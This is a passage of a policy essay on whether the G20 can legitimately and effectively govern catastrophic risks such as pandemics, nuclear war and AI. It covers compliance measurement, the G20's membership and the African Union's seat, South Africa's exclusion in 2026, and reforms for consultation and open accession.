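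The team found larger effects in studies that measured from the date of signing than in those that measured from ratification or from the treaty taking legal force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiations may influence governments through contact with other officials and a sense of what others expect. If so, a summit could produce some of the same benefit without a treaty. A less favorable explanation is that governments sign when they have already decided to act, a problem that also affects the Toronto scores.

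### Where catastrophic risk has rules at all

Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, tried to map which dangers governments have failed to address, something neither the compliance scores nor the treaty study shows. They wrote the survey in 2019, as researchers at the University of Cambridge, and listed the treaties, organisations and expert groups that dealt with each hazard.

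The study found that international law covered nuclear weapons and climate change but mostly lacked clear means of enforcement. It found that other risks, including solar geoengineering and catastrophic uses of AI, were largely or completely neglected, and that no central body had the power to coordinate the response or look out for new dangers. The section on AI is out of date because it predates the G7's code and the UN's scientific panel, though neither can compel a developer to do anything.

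The most striking part is their comparison of the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, which would count equally in a tally of treaties. The organisation overseeing the chemical treaty had about 500 staff, a yearly budget of around €70 million and a system of inspections. The biological treaty had three staff and no means of verification, although an engineered disease could kill far more people than a chemical attack.

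Asteroid risk was better governed. The group that plans missions to deflect asteroids admits only participants able to contribute to space missions, but it is connected to a UN committee whose recommendations go to the General Assembly. Rhodes and Kemp thought this arrangement worked well for detecting asteroids and preventing impacts, but less well for preparing for an impact. It helps that hardly any government would gain from failing to deflect an asteroid.

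### What a fair comparison would need

*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes how some researchers distinguish outputs, outcomes and impacts. For a pandemic agreement, a new surveillance law would be an output, faster reporting of outbreaks would be an outcome, and fewer deaths would be an impact. The Toronto analysts mainly record outputs and some outcomes, and check whether they match a promise. The studies behind the PNAS paper tested whether outcomes and impacts differed from what would have happened without the treaty. Because these tests differ, a summit can do well on the first while a treaty that did more good does badly on the second.

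A fair comparison would apply the same test to both, for the same countries, problem and period, and would estimate what would have happened without the promises. It would sample promises at random instead of choosing those that are easy to measure within a year.

Good data are hard to get on both sides. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that countries report on their own progress under the International Health Regulations, that critics regularly question these reports because governments can manipulate them, and that outside evaluations are voluntary. The Toronto scores are better in this respect because outsiders award them whether or not a government agrees. Climate data are improving, and researchers can now compare emissions with the G20's compliance scores. In *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time*, Elliott (2026) uses reports under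 the Paris Agreement to examine whether G20 countries are on track for their targets.

Countries have asked the Pandemic Fund for far more money than it has, so many reasonable applications fail. Researchers could therefore compare how quickly outbreaks are detected in countries that narrowly won a grant and in those that narrowly missed one. They could make the same comparison for a WHO programme that had to turn countries away, and then see whether the fund or the programme achieved more per dollar.

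That would not work for a nuclear war or an AI system that escapes control, because there are no past cases to count. Even if an agreement halved the yearly chance of such a disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance of getting through 20 years without one would rise only from 82 to 90 percent. Two decades without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence that the agreement had worked. Researchers would have to measure things that probably affect the risk, such as how many warheads are ready to launch at short notice, or how many AI developers let outsiders test their models before release.

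## Who is left out: the dispute over legitimacy

Preventing a catastrophe has no visible result, so a small group of states will find it hard to win acceptance for this work by pointing to what it has achieved. Outsiders are likely to ask who chose the group's members, and in the G20's case two finance officials drew up the list over the telephone.

### How the G20 got its members

Vestergaard (2011), in *The G20 and Beyond*, quotes the political economist Robert Wade's account of the 1999 call in which Timothy Geithner of the US Treasury and Caio Koch-Weser of the German finance ministry chose the G20's members. They included Canada and South Africa and left out Spain, Nigeria and Egypt. They then sent their list to the other G7 finance ministries, and the invitations went out. Vestergaard thinks Argentina, Australia and Saudi Arabia got in largely because they were good allies of the United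 States. He also repeats a story that Argentina owed its place to a friendship between the US treasury secretary, Larry Summers, and Domingo Cavallo, who had lived together as students at Harvard. That story is doubtful because Cavallo was not a minister in 1999.

No formula determines the G20's membership. Esade's *From G20 to global leadership* points out that Spain and the Netherlands have larger economies than some members. The G20 also has no procedure for adding or removing a country as its economy grows or shrinks.

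Jonas Gahr Støre, then Norway's foreign minister, made one of the best-known attacks on the G20 in a 2010 interview with Spiegel Online, *Norway Takes Aim at G-20*. He called it a "self-appointed group" without a mandate, and one of the greatest setbacks for international cooperation since the Second World War. He argued that South Africa did not represent Africa there, nor Saudi Arabia the Arab world. He feared that the G20 would settle matters belonging to the WHO or the WTO before those organisations' other members had their say.

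Norway had its own interests at stake, and Støre mentioned its gas exports and aid budget as reasons to include it. By November 2025 he was prime minister, Norway had been a G20 guest for two years, and he was much friendlier to the group. In *The Prime Minister's contribution to the publication* (Norway, Office of the Prime Minister, 2025), he called the G20 a "cornerstone in global governance" and wondered whether it now had too many participants. He still wanted it to respect the "unique legitimacy" of universal institutions. His change in tone suggests that a host can soften the G20's critics by inviting them, though the next host does not have to invite them again.

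The G20 cannot make law for other countries, so its critics have a stronger case when they object that its members can harm those countries, or leave them unprotected, without consulting them. G20 countries hold most of the votes in the IMF, and in 2021 they received most of the COVID-19 vaccines. The objection is even stronger for catastrophic risks. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve people in Bangladesh, a country of more than 170 million with no seat in the G20. If the G20 governed such risks, the governments responsible for much of the danger would write the safety rules, and many of the people exposed to it would have no way to object.

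### How many states have a voice

Vestergaard counted 173 countries that the G20 permanently excluded. That was every UN member at the time without a seat of its own. Countries can also have some voice through the European Union or the African Union (AU), and the table counts each UN member once:

| Members of the G20 | UN states they include | Already counted | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
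| 19 countries | 19 | None | 19 | 19 |
| European Union | 27 | France, Germany, Italy | 24 | 43 |
| African Union | 54 | South Africa | 53 | 96 |

The AU has 55 members, but one of them, the Sahrawi Republic in Western Sahara, does not belong to the UN. So 96 of the UN's 193 members have some voice in the G20 and 97 have none, but those 96 hold nearly four-fifths of the world's population. The states left out include many small islands, but also Pakistan, Bangladesh, the Philippines, Vietnam and Iran.

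Even 96 is a generous count, because a country that shares a regional seat has much less influence than one with its own. France can object to a sentence in a draft or accept it in exchange for something else, while Ghana can do so only if the AU takes up its concern. France can also raise its concerns through the EU's seat.

Regional bodies also differ in what they can promise. EU members have given the EU the power to negotiate trade deals for them, so its officials can offer a tariff cut and deliver it. The AU has no such power over African tariffs or budgets.

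Countries that share a seat must also agree on a position. If each of the AU's 55 members independently had a 98 percent chance of accepting a common position, they would reach consensus only about a third of the time. The AU's rules allow a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, which makes a position much easier to reach but leaves the outvoted countries with a representative who argues against them. The AU has also suspended several governments that took power in coups, including those of Mali and Niger, and suspended governments have no part in its decisions.

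### What the African Union gained in 2023

India proposed the AU's membership when it hosted the G20 in 2023, and the other members agreed at the New Delhi summit. The lack of rules that critics complain about made it easier to correct the G20's largest gap, since members needed no treaty amendment or ratification. It also made the decision look arbitrary, because no rule explains why the AU has a seat and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) does not. ASEAN has a larger combined economy than the AU, but only one of its eleven members, Indonesia, belongs to the G20. Admitting ASEAN on the same terms would raise the number of countries represented from 96 to 106.

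Wilson Center's *African Union becomes full member G20* (2024) reports that the chair of the AU's assembly represents the union at G20 summits, with help from the head of its permanent commission. The chair changes every year and passed from Angola to Burundi in 2026. To provide some continuity, the AU agreed on six priorities for its first three years in the G20, including vaccine manufacturing and reform of the international financial system. AU members have hardly ever reached consensus, according to an opinion article in Business Report (2025).

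African countries held common positions in the WHO's pandemic talks, and the African Union's finance ministers have endorsed a joint declaration on debt. *Empowering Africas Voice Within the G20 Outcomes Report* (2026), from the South African Institute of International Affairs, warns that "presence is not power" and describes a single African voice as the continent's most powerful asset and the hardest to sustain.

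Alfaro-Pelico (2026), in *How the African Union Is Navigating the United States’ G20 Presidency*, asks what the African Union (AU) gains from its seat now that the United States, as G20 president, has rewritten the agenda. The AU can refuse to accept a declaration, but it cannot bring back the working groups on health and development. France and Japan cannot bring them back either, so this weakness applies to every seat except the host's.

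### South Africa's year outside

President Trump announced in late November 2025 that South Africa would not receive an invitation to the 2026 G20. In a post reproduced by the G20 Research Group, he called the country "not a country worthy of Membership anywhere" and repeated his claim of a genocide against its white farmers, which experts and the South African government reject. Days earlier, in Johannesburg, the other leaders had affirmed in a text the United States did not endorse that all members should take part in every G20 event "on an equal footing".

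South Africa's response was inconsistent. On 4 December a presidential spokesman said the country was ready to wait out the year and did not expect others to lobby for it (Arab News, *South Africa prepared to ‘take a break’ from G20 after US ban*). Six days later the foreign ministry asked all the other members to object to the country's exclusion (Fabricius 2025, *SA formally asks fellow G20 members to object to its exclusion*). Zane Dangor, South Africa's sherpa, argued that members could disinvite a country only by consensus.

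The G20 has no charter, so Dangor could appeal only to custom. Precedent partly supports him. The other seven members of the G8 acted together to exclude Russia in 2014. In 2022 several G20 members wanted to keep Russia out, but Indonesia, as host, refused. Indonesia's refusal also suggests, however, that the host decides in practice.

At the first sherpa meeting, on 15 and 16 December, many members objected. They included the EU, the AU, Germany, France, Britain, China, Canada and Brazil, according to a source cited in *Several G20 members privately objected to the US excluding SA* (Fabricius, 2025). The US sherpa called the decision final and gave two main reasons: President Ramaphosa had refused to hand over the presidency to the acting US ambassador, whom South Africa considered too junior, and South Africa had presented the Johannesburg declaration as a consensus despite US objections.

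The second complaint has some merit, because South Africa knew about the objection. Sidiropoulos defends the declaration, arguing that a state should not gain a veto by staying away. Her argument is reasonable for a state that simply doesn't turn up, but less so for one that clearly objected in advance. In either case, barring a member from a year of meetings is far out of proportion to a dispute about one text.

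Rubio gave another reason for excluding South Africa, that it was no longer among the 20 largest economies, and welcomed Poland to its "rightful place" in the G20. By that test, Argentina should have lost its invitation too, but it kept its seat. Argentina had been the only member besides the United States to withhold support from the Johannesburg declaration.

All of the objectors attended the meeting in Washington. The Guardian Nigeria's *S’Africa absent as U.S. hosts first G20 Sherpa meeting* lists every member except South Africa as attending, with Poland as the only full guest. The objectors may have judged that a boycott would reduce their influence without bringing South Africa back, but their protest had no consequences for the United States.

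On 21 October 2026, Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, told a conference in Berlin that he was still pressing for South Africa to be at the Miami summit, according to dpa-AFX's *Merz pocht auf Südafrikas Teilnahme am G20-Gipfel* (2026), which noted that President Putin had been invited. Five days later Roelf Meyer, South Africa's ambassador in Washington, said his country had moved on and was already talking to Britain about 2027 (Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026)). South Africa was still not on the summit list at the end of October, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026).

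The number of states with some representation in the G20 remained 96 throughout the year because South Africa was still represented through the African Union's seat, though this is probably little comfort to the South African government.

South Africa has no nuclear weapons and no leading AI company, so an agreement on either subject could work without it. A later host might exclude China or Russia in the same way, and the other members would have no rule to cite. The risk of exclusion is much lower at the UN, which can expel a member only if the Security Council recommends it and the General Assembly agrees. The UN has never expelled a member.

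### In defence of small groups

Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so people in small states have far more voting weight than people in large ones. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and India more than 1.4 billion, which gives a Tuvaluan over 100,000 times the weight of an Indian. States with less than a tenth of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority. The Security Council, the UN's most powerful organ, treats states unequally by giving five of them a veto. Universal membership allows every state to take part in the UN but doesn't guarantee it much influence.

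Many governments also do not represent their own people. North Koreans, for example, have no say in how their government votes at the UN. This is a good reason not to treat a General Assembly majority as the opinion of humanity, but it does little to strengthen the G20's claim to legitimacy, because the G20 also includes unrepresentative governments, such as those of China, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

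Thakur offers another defence of small groups in *Restoring multilateralism*, arguing that they multiplied because universal institutions had failed to deliver, and that they include only the "relevant countries". But a country can be relevant because it could cause a disaster or because it would suffer from one. In the case of frontier AI, perhaps two countries could cause a disaster, while all countries would suffer from it.

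A small group needs much less permission to restrain its own members than to impose costs or new dangers on others. If the United States and China agreed to limit their own AI developers, an excluded country could complain that the limits were too weak, but hardly that the two had no right to set them. If G20 members decided to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, they might change the rainfall in countries outside the group, which would have good reason to demand a say. Tariffs on countries outside a climate club fall somewhere in between.

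The G20's defenders also argue that its effectiveness makes up for its lack of representation. Vestergaard denies this trade-off. He examined two of the G20's most praised achievements, voting reform at the IMF and World Bank and the Basel III rules for banks, and concluded that they amounted to almost nothing. That was a fair warning in 2011, when neither had taken full effect, but it now looks too harsh, since banks hold more capital than they did before the financial crisis.

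Results can win acceptance when everyone can see them. In 2009 people could watch credit return and trade recover. A group that made an engineered pandemic less likely would have no such visible result, so it would have to rely more on a fair procedure, unless it waited for a disaster and then handled it well.

### What makes people accept global bodies

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) provides some evidence on whether people care more about procedure or results, from a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world. In this kind of study, researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of an organisation and then ask how legitimate they find it. One person might read that it consults those affected by its decisions, and another that it does not. Because the assignment is random,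 a consistent difference in the answers must come from the descriptions.

An organisation's procedure and performance both affected people's views of it, whether the description concerned democracy, expertise or fairness. More qualities mattered for economic organisations than for security organisations, and the fewest mattered for climate organisations. Dellmuth and colleagues conclude that reducing legitimacy to any single quality would be a mistake.

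This is evidence that good results alone will not satisfy the people left out, and that giving everyone a vote is not enough either. But it does not show how much good performance would make up for a bad procedure. The participants were also reacting to short descriptions of organisations that most people rarely think about. Governments decide whether to adopt a G20 standard, and they care about influence and money as well as fairness. A government might accept a process its citizens would find unfair, as Norway's apparently did once it could take part.

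### Seats, consultation and open texts

The most ambitious remedy is Vestergaard's proposal to replace the G20 with a Global Economic Council of 25 seats, attached to the IMF and World Bank. Africa, Asia, Europe, and the Americas with Australasia would each get four seats. The other nine would be allocated by economic output, which in 2011 would have given Africa four seats in total and each of the other regions seven. Groups of at least three countries would share each seat and elect their representative, with votes weighted by GDP.

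Every country would then be represented, in a council only slightly larger than the G20. However, the GDP rule would leave the poorest states with almost no votes. Tuvalu, for example, produces less than a millionth of the world's output. The larger obstacle is that countries such as Argentina and South Africa have no reason to give up a guaranteed seat for a share in one. Governments have not created the council.

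It is easier to add shared seats to the existing G20, as members did for the African Union (AU). Vestergaard dismisses this approach as mainly cosmetic. That seems unfair in the AU's case, because it can now block a declaration. However, each new seat also adds another government or organisation that has to agree.

Wade, who wanted to replace the G20 in 2011, has since supported a more modest plan. *How to Enable G20 To Address Major Challenges* (Bradlow and Wade, 2025) proposes keeping the current members and having them consult their neighbours through regional groups. The idea comes from the Financial Stability Board, which has six such groups, each co-chaired by a member and a non-member. No G20 member would lose its seat, so the plan is probably the most achievable of these reforms. Its weakness is that members could ignore what their neighbours tell them.

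A weak form of formal G20 reporting to the UN already exists. South Africa's sherpa briefed the General Assembly in March 2025. Officials from Italy, Indonesia and Brazil had given similar briefings since 2021, according to *Global Governance Group (3G)* by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Global Governance Group, an informal coalition of small and medium-sized states led by Singapore, tries to connect the G20 with the rest of the UN. Its statement at the 2025 briefing lists 30 members, 24 of which have no voice in the G20 even through the EU or AU (Global Governance Group, 2025).

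These briefings depend on the host's goodwill and do not oblige the G20 to change anything. They would be more useful if the host gave them while the text was still in draft and published a written answer to the main objections. Britain could easily do both in 2027 for the Manchester Compact.

Open accession lets any state adopt a text after the founders have agreed on it, which avoids crowding the first negotiation. More than 140 countries associated themselves with the Copenhagen Accord this way, despite the anger over how a few leaders had written it. But states that join later have to accept the text as written. A fairer version would give every state that joins an equal say when the text is revised. This would slow revisions, but it would be worth it in an agreement to warn other countries about serious AI incidents, because a country with no AI company of its own still needs the warning.

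None of these reforms would have protected South Africa. For that, the G20 would need a written rule that the host must invite every member unless all the others agree to suspend it. The member facing suspension could not have a vote, because it would block the decision. The United States would probably refuse such a rule while it is host, but it might find the rule more attractive in 2027, when another country is host.
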